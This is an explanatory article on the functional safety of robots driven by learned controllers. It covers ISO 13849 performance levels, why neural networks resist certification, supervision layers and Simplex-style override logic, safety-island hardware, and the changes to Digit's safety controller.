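# Safety supervision layers and certified joint microcontrollers for robots run by learned controllers

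## Functional safety, and why learned controllers fall outside it

A learned controller is a neural network, trained on data or in simulation, that chooses a robot's motions. Safety engineers cannot certify it by the methods they use for presses, saws and conventional industrial robots, so they add separate logic that is simple enough to certify. This logic usually sits in two places. A supervision layer monitors the whole robot and can limit, replace or stop the learned controller's commands. For joint-level safety, a certified microcontroller inside each joint's motor drive runs protective functions.

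Safety supervision layers and certified joint microcontrollers both belong to functional safety, the part of machine safety that deals with hazards caused by control system failures. The main functional safety standard for machinery is ISO 13849. In a 2012–2013 survey by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, about 90% of 715 respondents used it. IEC 61508 and its adaptation for machinery, IEC 62061, similarly cover electrical and electronic systems. Robots also have their own standards.

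A robot arm might pack bottles into crates at a bench where people also work. A vision-language-action model controls the arm. This neural network turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue bottles in the left crate", into motion commands.

### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

A hazard is a potential source of harm. At the bench, the obvious hazard is the moving arm, which can strike a worker's head or crush a hand against a crate. Designers first try to remove a hazard through the design itself, with a lighter arm or weaker motors, and then add protective measures against the remaining risk. A protective measure that depends on the control system is called a safety function. It is a specified action that reduces a specified risk, such as stopping the arm when somebody reaches into the crate. A safety function runs through a chain of sensor, logic and actuator,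 and engineers have to assess the whole chain because even a perfect computer can't stop the arm if the relay behind it has welded shut.

Designers must now write a detailed specification for every safety function. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), whose institute tests safety equipment, lists the required details in *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). They include the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function is active, the machine's behaviour when power fails, how often a demand will occur and the conditions for a restart. For the bench, the trigger might be a hand interrupting a light curtain, and the reaction might be to bring every joint to a standstill within a stated number of milliseconds.

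The reaction ends in a safe state, the condition a machine must reach after a fault or a danger. For most machinery, this means standing still with the power off. Engineers call a machine fail-passive if it is safe without power, which is useful because it then needs no energy or computation to stay safe. A robot that has to balance is an exception because it falls when it loses power.

Machinery standards distinguish three ways of stopping:

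- **Stop category 0** cuts power at once. A motor drive does this with safe torque off, a function that reliably prevents the motor from producing torque.
- **Stop category 1** brakes the motor under power and then cuts the power. The drive either monitors the deceleration down to standstill or removes torque after a fixed time.
- **Stop category 2** brakes in the same way but keeps power on, so that the motor stands still and resists outside forces.

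Even for the packing arm, a category 0 stop needs some care, because a raised arm without torque sinks under gravity. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a handbook on applying ISO 13849, single out vertical axes for this reason. They say the designer has to add mechanical brakes or an equivalent, which then become part of the safety function.

### How engineers grade a safety function

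ISO 13849 defines five Performance Levels (PL) for the reliability of safety functions, from a to e, with e the highest. Each safety function has its own level, so one machine may have functions at several levels.

The designer first determines the performance level (PL) that the risk requires. This depends on whether the likely injury is reversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a paper-cutting guillotine, whose safety functions need PL e because the knife can amputate fingers, the operator's hands go under it in every cycle, and the blade drops too fast to avoid. For industrial robots, the robot standard itself specified the level for many years. *Optimizing functional safety for industrial robots*, a 2022 white paper by Kumar, Yang and Schneider from the chipmaker Texas Instruments,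 gives the requirement as PL d with a structure that tolerates any single fault.

The designer then has to show that the function reaches its level, using PFHD, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from working when needed. IEC 61508 and IEC 62061 use the same quantity for their Safety Integrity Levels (SIL), so the two scales can be compared.

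| Performance Level | PFHD, per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The 2023 edition renamed the quantity PFH, an average frequency, but DGUV notes that this changed nothing technically. Averaged over many machines, a PL d function fails dangerously about once in 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation, and a PL e function about once in 1,140 to 11,400. An operator with a thousand functions at the weak end of PL d, all running continuously, should expect a dangerous failure about every six weeks, though most of these failures would hurt nobody.

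Four ingredients go into the PFHD. The architecture category describes how the control system is built and what happens to it when a part fails. (It has no connection with the stop categories.)

| Category | Structure | Effect of a fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | one channel | can disable the function | b |
| 1 | one channel of well-tried parts | can disable the function, but is less likely | c |
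| 2 | one channel plus test equipment | can disable the function until a test finds it | d |
| 3 | usually two channels | no single fault disables the function; undetected faults may add up | e |
| 4 | usually two channels, closely monitored | neither one fault nor an accumulation disables the function | e |

Engineers next calculate the mean time to dangerous failure of each channel from data on its parts. If the parts fail at constant rates, the channel's mean time is the reciprocal of the sum of those rates. A mean time of 30 to 100 years counts as high. Outside Category 4, designers may not use a value above 100 years, however good their components, so that reliable parts cannot substitute for a sound structure.

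The cap of one hundred years equals 876,000 hours, so the best single channel without tests fails dangerously at a rate of 1/876,000, or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That falls in PL c, just short of PL d. A designer who wants PL d has to add test equipment or a second channel. Microprocessors are even more limited, because complex electronics cannot count as well-tried components and are therefore excluded from Category 1.

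Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, measured by failure rate, that the system's own tests detect. Coverage below 60% is classed as none, and coverage of 99% or more as high. In a two-channel system, the tests are meant to find the first failure before the other channel fails too. Detection counts only if the system also reaches its safe state in time.

Two channels help only as long as they fail independently, so the last factor is common-cause failure, in which heat, dirt or a voltage surge disables both at once. Designers score their system on a checklist of eight countermeasures, such as physical separation (15 points) and different technology in each channel (20), and need 65 points out of 100. According to Hauke and colleagues, a passing score corresponds to assuming that at most 2% of a channel's dangerous failures strike both channels at once. For the channel in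 the calculation above, 2% is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, well within PL e. At 10%, the rate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and shared causes alone would lower the function to PL d.

Most designers read the result off a chart that the standard's committee computed with Markov models, which track the probability that a system is in each of its working and failed states. Others calculate it directly. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a new technical report in the same series, covers direct calculation.

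*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, cites a worked example of an emergency stop for an ordinary machine. The button and its wiring contribute 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, the safety computer with its input and output modules 5.00 × 10⁻⁹, and the two contactors (heavy relays) that cut the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The sum is about 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the lower limit of the band for PL e, the highest grade. A cross-check under IEC 62061, using the pessimistic 10% for common-cause failures, gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ for the same hardware. Two accepted methods can therefore differ by a factor of 1.7 and still agree on the grade, so the second digit of a PFHD has little significance.

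### Random and systematic faults

These calculations all concern random hardware faults, such as a transistor shorting or a contact welding. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail this way, but manufacturers can estimate the failure rate from large numbers of identical parts.

Systematic faults enter a system when somebody specifies, designs, builds or modifies it, and they produce the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Hauke and colleagues describe them as faults that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating methods or the documentation can remove. A wrong specification is the classic example, and software errors make up a large proportion of the rest.

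Duplicating hardware does little against systematic faults. If two computers run the same faulty program, both make the same mistake at the same time, and a circuit that compares their outputs detects no difference. Nobody has a failure rate for a misunderstanding in a requirements document, so ISO 13849 contains no number for systematic faults. Designers instead have to show that they worked in a way that keeps such faults out, and a low PFHD does not make up for failing to do so. For software, this means following the V model. The team writes a specification, breaks it down into a system design and then into modules, and codes the modules. It then tests from the modules up to the whole system, checking each level against the document written for it. The requirements are stricter at higher Performance Levels, and after a modification the team has to repeat the affected steps.

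### Why a neural network does not fit

Suppose the packing arm drives into a worker's hand because the worker is wearing a blue glove and the instruction was to pick up blue bottles. No component has failed. The processor did the controller's calculations correctly and would produce the same result again from the same inputs. The fault is therefore systematic, and each of the usual defences against systematic faults is difficult to apply to a learned controller.

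Developers train a vision-language-action model on recorded examples because nobody can write down the correct motion for every possible image. The examples stand in for a specification, but they cover only the recorded situations. In a new situation, a tester has no document to check the arm's behavior against.

Code review is no more effective, because a network's behaviour comes from its weights and not from the fairly short program that runs it, which an inspector could read. The weights are often billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper from Omron, a Japanese manufacturer of automation and safety equipment, says that faults in a network's inner layers are hard to find, so engineers have to judge the network by its final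 output.

Testing cannot cover every possible input to a learned controller that uses camera images. Safety logic with ten on/off inputs has 1,024 input combinations, and an engineer can try them all. The number of possible colour images 224 pixels square has more than 360,000 digits, though nearly all of those images are noise. With ordinary software, testers can use the specification and the branches of the code to sort inputs into groups that the program handles alike, then test a few from each group, but there is no dependable way to do this for a large neural network.

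Instead of explaining a learned controller's behavior, a developer could count its failures. Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, the least strict rate PL d allows, takes about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would need nearly three and a half years to accumulate those hours. The count starts again whenever the developer retrains the model, which happens often, because retraining can change every weight and the old evidence applies only to the previous network.

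The count would also assume a steady error rate, which Omron gives good reason to doubt. PFHD calculations assume a constant failure rate in service, but a network's error rate depends on how closely its inputs resemble its training data, so it varies with new packaging, a different lamp or a change of season.

The white paper's other main argument, which is weaker, is that engineers cannot detect a faulty network by running two copies and comparing them, because identical inputs may give different outputs. That is true of systems that draw their outputs at random. But a network with fixed weights and controlled arithmetic always gives the same output for the same input, so a comparison would catch a damaged chip quite well. It would not catch the mistake with the blue glove, because both copies would reach for it.

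DGUV notes that the software section of the 2023 edition of ISO 13849 contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, Andrew Johnston, a functional safety specialist at the chip designer Imagination Technologies, says that some standards expressly exclude AI from high-integrity functions, while newer ones are attempts to find a credible way to allow it. The exclusion may not last, but ISO 13849 currently gives designers no procedure for bringing a vision-language-action model to PL d.

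### Leaving the network uncertified

Engineers commonly leave the network without any safety grade and make separate, deterministic logic responsible for every safety function. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023) allows this. According to its introduction, only the safety-related part of a control system has to meet the requirements, and that part may be separate from the rest of the machine's control. Omron likewise confines AI to the parts that no safety function relies on.

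Safety logic must actually be separate from ordinary software. Hauke and colleagues require that when the two share a machine, ordinary software must never overwrite a safety variable, and a safety signal must always take priority. For example, a designer may not let the arm move when either the network or the safety logic permits it. Kumar and colleagues describe the traditional way to separate them in hardware, which places two safety controllers beside the main processor, each with its own data, clock and power paths.

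With this arrangement, a bad command from the network counts as a demand on the safety system, like a hand in the light curtain, rather than a failure of it. Some architectures require more frequent testing when demands are frequent. In Category 2, the test equipment must check the channel at least a hundred times as often as demands occur, or else test at the moment of the demand and still stop the machine in time. If a network ran into its speed limit once a minute, the first option would require a test every 0.6 seconds.

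The certified logic also covers only the hazards that someone specified. If a worker asks the arm to pass an open bottle of acid, the arm can spill acid on the worker while moving at a permitted speed and with every safety function working as designed. Listing the hazards is much harder for an arm that takes written instructions than for a machine with one fixed task, which has fairly few, and no Performance Level measures how complete the list is.

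A supervision layer puts the logic in a single safety controller above the joints, which may be a safety PLC (an industrial computer built and certified for safety functions) or an isolated safety processor on a larger chip. At the packing bench, it receives the light curtain's signal and the positions of all the joints. While nobody is near, it passes the network's commands through unchanged. When a worker reaches in, it can cap the arm's speed or order a category 1 stop, whatever the network commands next. Because it has data on the whole arm, it can also enforce limits that no single joint could check, such as a boundary the gripper must not cross.

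Joint-level safety puts the logic in the drives. The microcontroller in the elbow measures that motor's position and speed, holds them to fixed limits, and switches to safe torque off when the motor exceeds one. It needs no camera or knowledge of the task, but it has no information about where the worker is. Engineers still have to decide how much of the drive must meet the standard. Adam White, a division president at the chipmaker Infineon, asks in Semiconductor Engineering whether functional safety ends at the microcontroller or extends to the power stage, the transistors that feed current to the motor. ISO 13849 is usually read to mean that the safety chain extends to the outputs of the parts that switch the power. The motor is excluded if the machine is harmless without power, but a raised arm could fall, so its holding brake is included.

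## A supervision layer above the learned controller

The supervision layer at the packing bench is a short program that runs in an endless loop on the safety controller. Each pass takes a fixed time, typically a few milliseconds, during which the controller reads its inputs, applies its rules in a fixed order, sets its outputs and tests part of its own hardware. The vision-language-action model runs on a different processor at its own, usually slower, rate.

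### What happens in one cycle

Safety inputs are usually duplicated. The light curtain has two output wires, the emergency stop button has two contacts, and each joint has either two position sensors or one sensor whose signal contains a built-in check. If two signals that should agree differ for more than a moment, the safety controller treats the difference as a fault and stops the arm.

The safety controller next compares the measured motion with its limits. Suppose the gripper is limited to 0.25 metres per second while a worker is at the bench. If the arm reaches out 0.8 metres and only its base joint turns, at 0.5 radians per second, the gripper moves at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 metres per second, which is too fast. When several joints turn at once, the calculation becomes a matrix multiplication, v = J(q)q̇, where v is the gripper's velocity, q̇ is the list of joint speeds, and J(q) is the Jacobian,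 a matrix that depends on the joint angles q. The angles and speeds come from the sensors, so the result is valid whatever the network commanded.

The safety controller has fairly limited options when the arm moves too fast. It can send a lower speed limit to the ordinary motion software, which then slows the arm. Multiplying every joint speed by the same factor, here 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, keeps the gripper on the same path. This doesn't require trusting the motion software, because the safety controller keeps measuring the speed and orders a stop if the arm is still too fast after a set delay. The stop command bypasses the motion software and goes directly to the drives. The arm then usually stays still until somebody presses a reset button, even if the hand has already left the light curtain.

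The safety controller sends each drive a signal that allows it to run. When the signal disappears, the drive removes torque, either at once or after braking. A cut cable or a dead power supply therefore has much the same effect as a deliberate stop. This convention suits any fail-passive machine.

A mobile robot needs more inputs than an arm at a bench. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026), who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, proposes a supervisor for wheeled warehouse robots that travel at up to 2 metres per second. Negri starts with a robot whose safety logic can only let it run normally or trigger an emergency stop. The analysis uses STPA, a method for finding commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even when every part works as designed. In one scenario, a passing robot blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds just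 as a person steps into the blind spot. In another, fifty robots share a system meant for twenty, and the processing delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no component has failed. A robot at full speed travels 36 centimetres in 180 milliseconds.

Negri's supervisor has three parts. A monitor measures delays and sensor health, and checks for inputs unlike the training data. A state predictor simulates the next moments, and a decision engine can change the operating mode, lower the speed or order an emergency stop. The robot is limited to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person, and to half that within 1 metre. If the monitor finds that perception has degraded, the robot has two seconds to slow to 0.5 metres per second. It could cover almost four metres in that time, so this rule suits gradual problems, such as a dirty sensor. The distance limits have to handle a person who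 steps out in front of the robot.

The supervisor's commands must also reach the robot. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency stop, and the robot drives on because its watchdog, a timer that should stop it when expected messages cease, does not trip. Negri therefore requires the robot to acknowledge each safety command within 10 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the supervisor repeats the command up to three times, aiming to deliver every command within 50 milliseconds. Four attempts at 10-millisecond intervals fit into that time, but they won't get through interference that lasts a second, so the robot still needs a working watchdog.

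All of these figures are targets. In March 2026, Negri had not yet scheduled the first trial, which would involve ten robots for thirty days. The monitor and the state predictor would also be harder to certify than the program at the packing bench because they are much more complex.

### Simplex and the doer-checker pattern

The idea of supervising an untrusted controller is older than today's neural networks. In the 1990s, Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture so that engineers could install new control software that might contain errors on a running system.

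A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple, verified fallback controller, and decision logic that connects one or the other to the machine. In each cycle, both controllers calculate a command from the same measurements. The decision logic passes on the complex controller's command as long as the machine will remain in the recoverable set, and switches to the fallback if the machine is about to leave it. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe, and working out its boundary is the difficult part.

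The safety argument rests on three conditions:

- The fallback keeps the machine safe from every state in the recoverable set.
- The decision logic always switches before the machine leaves that set.
- The complex controller cannot interfere with the fallback, the decision logic or the switch.

The safety argument does not depend on the quality of the complex controller, so it still holds after a developer retrains the neural network. A poor network reduces performance, because the robot spends more of its time under the fallback controller.

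*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to vehicles, drones and robots that use large pretrained networks. In its research agenda, testing reveals how the network fails and helps set the thresholds for intervention. Formal verification supplies the monitors and constraints, and a Simplex layer enforces them while the machine runs. This layer may switch to the verified controller or use a shield, which corrects unsafe commands and otherwise leaves the network in control.

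They also want to keep large pretrained networks out of direct control. Such a network would help build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties, and other software would reason from it. The packing arm's network, however, commands the motion directly. This leaves no intermediate description for an engineer to check, so the supervision layer has to work from the arm's physical state and its own sensors.

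The doer-checker pattern needs fewer components than Simplex. The doer produces commands, and an independent checker tests them or their effects and withdraws permission to run when a test fails. NXP, a chipmaker that sells safety processors, recommends the pattern for robots because safety then does not depend on a single component. The checker's task is usually much easier than the doer's. For example, working out how to grasp a bottle among other bottles takes a large neural network, while checking the gripper's speed takes one small matrix multiplication.

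In its basic form, the pattern has no second controller because the system shuts down on any failure. The packing arm works this way, and its only fallback is the drives' braking ramp and the holding brakes. A robot that falls over when it shuts down needs something closer to Simplex, with a fallback controller that can keep it balanced or lower it to the ground.

A broken checker is hard to notice because the robot works normally as long as the doer makes no mistakes. The failure may be discovered only when somebody reaches into the crate. The checker therefore needs regular tests and, for most robot safety functions, a second channel.

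### Keeping the safety controller independent

The third Simplex condition, that the complex controller cannot interfere with the safety program, depends mostly on hardware. If the two shared a processor, a heavy calculation by the learned controller could delay the safety program past its deadline. In shared memory, a stray write could change a speed limit from 0.25 to 25. A dip in a shared power supply could disable both programs when one of them needed to stop the robot.

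A safety program that shares the main computer's clock can underestimate speed if that clock runs fast. The program divides the change in position by the elapsed time, so a clock running at twice its proper rate would halve the calculated speed. A watchdog using the same clock would not detect the error. Safety controllers therefore have their own processor and memory, and their own power supply and clock or at least independent circuits that monitor them. They also need their own connections to the sensors and drives, because a fault in the main computer could corrupt joint positions that pass through it.

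The traditional safety controller is a safety PLC. In many models, two processors run the same program and compare results, and the PLC switches its outputs off if the results differ. The output modules also test that they can still switch off by doing so at intervals for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for a relay to react. Engineers build the program largely from certified blocks for common tasks, such as monitoring an emergency stop button.

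A fixed arm's safety PLC can sit in a cabinet beside the robot, wired to the light curtain, gates and drives. A mobile robot would need either a radio link to the cabinet or an onboard PLC, which takes up space and uses battery power.

Manufacturers can also build the safety controller into the robot's own electronics. Kumar and colleagues explain that a robot controller usually contains one processor for computing and another for communication, and that the designer can place two safety channels around them in three ways.

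| Layout | Safety channel 1 | Safety channel 2 | Additional safety chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual external | separate microcontroller | another separate microcontroller | 2 |
| Single integrated | part of the computing or communication processor | separate microcontroller | 1 |
| Dual integrated | part of the computing processor | part of the communication processor | 0 |

In every layout, the two safety channels are on different chips, so a single broken chip cannot disable both. The layouts differ in how close the safety logic is to the ordinary software. With two external microcontrollers, a failure of the computing processor affects neither safety channel. In the dual integrated layout, the same failure may disable one channel, leaving the other to stop the robot alone.

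Integration therefore depends on barriers inside the chip. In Texas Instruments' DRA82x processors, the safety channel runs on a safety island, a section of the chip with its own clock, power sources and peripherals. The island's processor cores run in lockstep, executing the same instructions while a circuit compares the results. The second channel runs on an isolated core in the company's AM243x microcontroller. Kumar and colleagues favour integration because it saves board space and components. Texas Instruments sells both chips, but the savings are real and especially useful in a robot that has to carry its electronics.

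### The safety island in NVIDIA's IGX Thor

NVIDIA's IGX Thor combines a safety island with the processor that runs the AI. NVIDIA says the module can perform up to 2,070 trillion low-precision operations per second, enough to run large neural networks on the robot. The island is much less powerful, at up to 12,000 DMIPS (very roughly 12 billion simple instructions per second), but that is ample for a program that compares speeds with limits. The island has its own inputs and outputs, power and clocks, and NVIDIA describes it as physically isolated from the main computing section.

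NVIDIA describes the island as "SIL 3 capable" under IEC 61508. The term means that a designer may use the island in a safety function up to SIL 3, but only if the sensors, software and actuators in that function also qualify.

By NVIDIA's count, the rest of the chip contains more than 22,000 safety mechanisms that detect hardware errors. Software collects the errors and reports them to the island and to a safety microcontroller outside the chip. NVIDIA names Infineon, NXP and Texas Instruments as partners for this microcontroller. Running one safety channel on the island and the other on the microcontroller would produce the single integrated layout.

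Halos Core, NVIDIA's operating software for the module, comes in two versions. The simpler one runs Linux on the main processor for the AI and other applications, and a small real-time operating system on the island. The other adds a hypervisor, a program that divides the main processor into virtual machines. Linux and the AI run in one virtual machine, and safety-critical functions run in another on QNX, a real-time operating system long used in certified products. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA offered registered developers early access to both versions, the second with QNX OS for Safety 8.0.

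The island separates safety software from Linux more fully than the hypervisor does. A hypervisor can prevent a crash in Linux from corrupting QNX's memory, but Linux and QNX still run on the same main processor and depend on its power and clock, while the island does not. QNX is useful for safety software that needs more computing power than the island has, and the final decision to stop can remain on the island.

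NVIDIA publishes an example of this division of labour, in which an autonomous forklift loads trailers. The forklift's own safety sensors often mistake the trailer walls or the cargo for obstacles and make it move very slowly. Cameras in the building track people and vehicles, and a program on the main processor turns their images into events, such as a person entering the loading area. Using these events, a state machine on the island temporarily mutes the forklift's own safety system when the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, and reactivates it when a worker enters.

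Muting needs more care than stopping because a mute signal that persists by mistake leaves the forklift with less protection than it would have without the cameras. If a stop signal fails to get through, a watchdog can still halt the forklift. The software therefore discards events that arrive too late, and a separate monitor restores the forklift's own safety system if a camera is blocked or the lighting changes too much. The state machine also depends on a neural network to detect people, so isolating the island protects only the last step.

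### How Digit's supervision layer developed

Digit, a two-legged robot from Agility Robotics, has mostly moved plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Its safety architecture has changed several times, and the company has been unusually open about the changes.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, Digit's only functional safety feature until the third generation was a remote emergency stop, which somebody had to press when they saw danger. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over when communication with the controller failed.

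The likely reason is that machines conventionally lose power when their permission signal disappears. Because the safety controller was external, any radio dropout could cut Digit's power and make it collapse, possibly onto the person the controller was meant to protect.

Agility Robotics next moved the safety controller into the robot. In March 2025, it announced a version of Digit with a safety PLC for functions at PL d and two emergency stop buttons, one on the robot and one on a wireless pendant. The PLC exchanges safety messages with other devices over FailSafe over EtherCAT, which adds checksums and a watchdog to each safety connection so that the devices detect corrupted or missing messages even though the network is not safety-rated.

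The new version also had a category 1 stop. *Built for the Real World* says that Digit now comes to a controlled stop before the power goes off, including when communication fails. The actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The connection between the safety controller and the drives no longer depends on radio.

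Agility Robotics says the PLC could also intervene if the main control system had a software bug or made a bad decision. However, the PLC can only respond to bad decisions whose effects it can detect. It could detect a joint moving too fast, but it would need reliable information about people to detect Digit walking towards somebody at a permitted speed. The company concluded that the changes were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

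Barriers limit how many robots a customer can use. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, says that a warehouse cannot take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. The company aims for "cooperative safety", in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. The distance matters because the robot weighs 129 kilograms and can carry another 22.7 kilograms.

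凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, gives the most detailed account of the new safety system. Digit 5 detects people using AI and several types of sensor, and can respond by moving out of the way, stopping or squatting. It uses lights, sounds and other signals to show people nearby how it is about to move. When somebody enters the danger zone, a separate safety controller inside the robot starts a graded series of protective responses. Claims Journal also mentions stopping and sitting, and describes the control mechanism as software-based, while Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, calls it an independent safety controller. Both descriptions can be correct, because a safety controller can be a program on a separate processor.

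Agility runs its people detection on IGX Thor. It is unclear whether the safety controller runs on the module's safety island, on a PLC like the earlier one or on something else, and which software carries out the squat. A safety controller can trigger a squat with a single signal, but the robot has to balance all the way down, which takes far more computation than applying a brake. If Digit 5 relies on its ordinary walking software to balance, the fallback can fail together with the controller it is supposed to replace, and the system does not meet the third Simplex condition. A verified squatting controller on separate hardware would meet it, but would be much harder to build.

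Agility has since returned to using equipment outside the robot, this time to supplement the onboard controller. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT Robotics will supply a pendant with which a person can stop Digit 5, and systems that give the robot safety information from beyond the range of its own sensors. With a safety controller on board, the robot need not fall if it loses its connection to this equipment, though it would still lose the additional information.

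Agility plans to give its first customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to start commercial sales at the end of that year, according to 凤凰网. The 65,000 hours that the company reports for Digit come from earlier models that worked behind barriers. They are evidence that Digit can do its job for long periods, but they provide very little evidence of how well the new safety controller protects a person standing next to it.

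## How a supervisor decides when to override

A supervision layer on any hardware needs a rule for when to override the learned controller. The simplest rules compare a measurement with a fixed limit. Others predict where the robot is heading, which lets the robot work closer to a hazard but requires a model of how it moves.

### Fixed limits

The supervisor enforces fixed limits on position, speed and force. For example, the gripper at the packing bench may not cross a boundary or exceed 0.25 metres per second near a worker, and it has to stop if it presses too hard against something.

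ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people, describes two ways to handle contact. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before anyone can touch it. Power and force limiting allows contact that is too gentle to injure. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) limited the energy of an impact with a person's hand to 0.265 joules if the hand could move away, and to 0.014 joules if the gripper could clamp it. For an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second, using v = √(2E/m).

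A supervisor's override logic can be simple enough to verify by formal proof. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor written in Lean 4, a language that allows computer-checked proofs about the same code that runs. The monitor has four thresholds: a warning distance, a stopping distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force. It assigns each situation a risk level and takes the matching action.

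| Risk level | Typical cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | person absent or far away | continue |
| Warning | person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | reduce speed |
| Danger | person within the stopping distance, or excessive force | protective stop |
| Emergency | emergency signal | emergency stop |

Rashid proved three main theorems about this program: the monitor takes only actions that its policy permits at the current risk level, it lets the robot continue unrestricted only when that level is safe, and it always picks the mildest permitted action. Rashid also ran seven scenarios from a collaborative assembly task, but the theorems cover every combination of thresholds and measurements.

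The theorems are so general that they depend little on the real robot, and they would still hold if somebody set the stopping distance to one millimetre. The proof rules out coding errors in the decision logic, which are one source of systematic faults, but it does not cover the choice of thresholds or the accuracy of the sensors. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot.

The monitor also checks each moment separately, as monitors with fixed limits generally do. Suppose a joint has a speed limit of 3 radians per second and is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its end stop. If it is turning toward the stop at 2.5 radians per second, it is within both its speed and position limits, but it may already be too late to brake.

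Designers can allow for a joint's stopping distance with a margin based on the highest permitted speed. If the joint brakes at 10 rad/s² and the supervisor needs 20 milliseconds to react, a joint limited to 2 rad/s travels 0.04 radians before it starts to brake and 0.2 radians while braking. The position limit must be 0.24 radians before the end stop. This is safe, but the joint loses almost 14 degrees of its range even when it is barely moving.

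### The recoverable set and the switching rule

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on supervising untrusted controllers, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it still satisfies the safety requirement, but no driver could stop it in time. The recoverable set excludes such states because the fallback can no longer keep the robot within its limits.

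For a single joint whose fallback is braking, the set has a simple formula. Let d be the distance to the limit, v the speed towards it, τ the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. The joint travels vτ before the brakes act and v²/(2a) while they slow it down, so it is recoverable if

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

With d = 0.2 rad, τ = 0.02 s and a = 10 rad/s², the condition becomes 0.02v + v²/20 ≤ 0.2, or v² + 0.4v − 4 ≤ 0. The highest speed that satisfies it is v = −0.2 + √4.04, or about 1.81 rad/s. An instant reaction would allow 2 rad/s. At 0.05 rad from the limit, the joint may move at up to about 0.82 rad/s, so it can use its whole range if it slows down as it approaches the limit.

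The formula assumes a constant speed during the reaction time. If the learned controller accelerates the joint at 10 rad/s² during those 20 milliseconds, the joint gains 0.2 rad/s before braking begins. Allowing for this reduces the permitted speed to about 1.62 rad/s. A designer who cannot trust the network's commands should use the lower figure.

Under the Simplex switching rule, the supervisor predicts the robot's state one cycle ahead. In the form given by *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), it passes on the learned controller's command only if the command would lead to a state in the recoverable set.

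The supervisor has to test the next state because waiting until the robot has left the set would be too late. Suppose the joint is 0.22 radians from its limit and moving at 1.9 rad/s. The maximum speed at that distance is about 1.91 rad/s, so the joint can still stop in time. The supervisor brakes now because if the network held 1.9 rad/s for another 10-millisecond cycle, the joint would be 0.201 radians from the limit, where the maximum is 1.81 rad/s.

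A formula for the recoverable set is much harder to find for an arm with seven joints and obstacles around it. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can calculate a set in advance, but for complex machines the calculation may be intractable or produce a set far smaller than the true one. The supervisor can instead simulate the fallback while the robot runs. It starts the simulation from the predicted next state and checks that the robot would stay within its limits and finish in a condition it can hold indefinitely. That condition is standstill for an arm and might be a circling path for an aeroplane. Simulation works better than a precalculated set when the surroundings change, but its errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

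The US Air Force uses this kind of supervisor on F-16 fighters, where the untrusted controller is a person but the override rule is the same. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected that a crash was close, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

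The designer must also decide when the supervisor should hand control back. A latched supervisor keeps the fallback running until a release condition is met, such as someone pressing the reset button at the packing bench. An unlatched supervisor returns control as soon as the robot is safely inside the set, which saves time but can cause repeated switching near the boundary.

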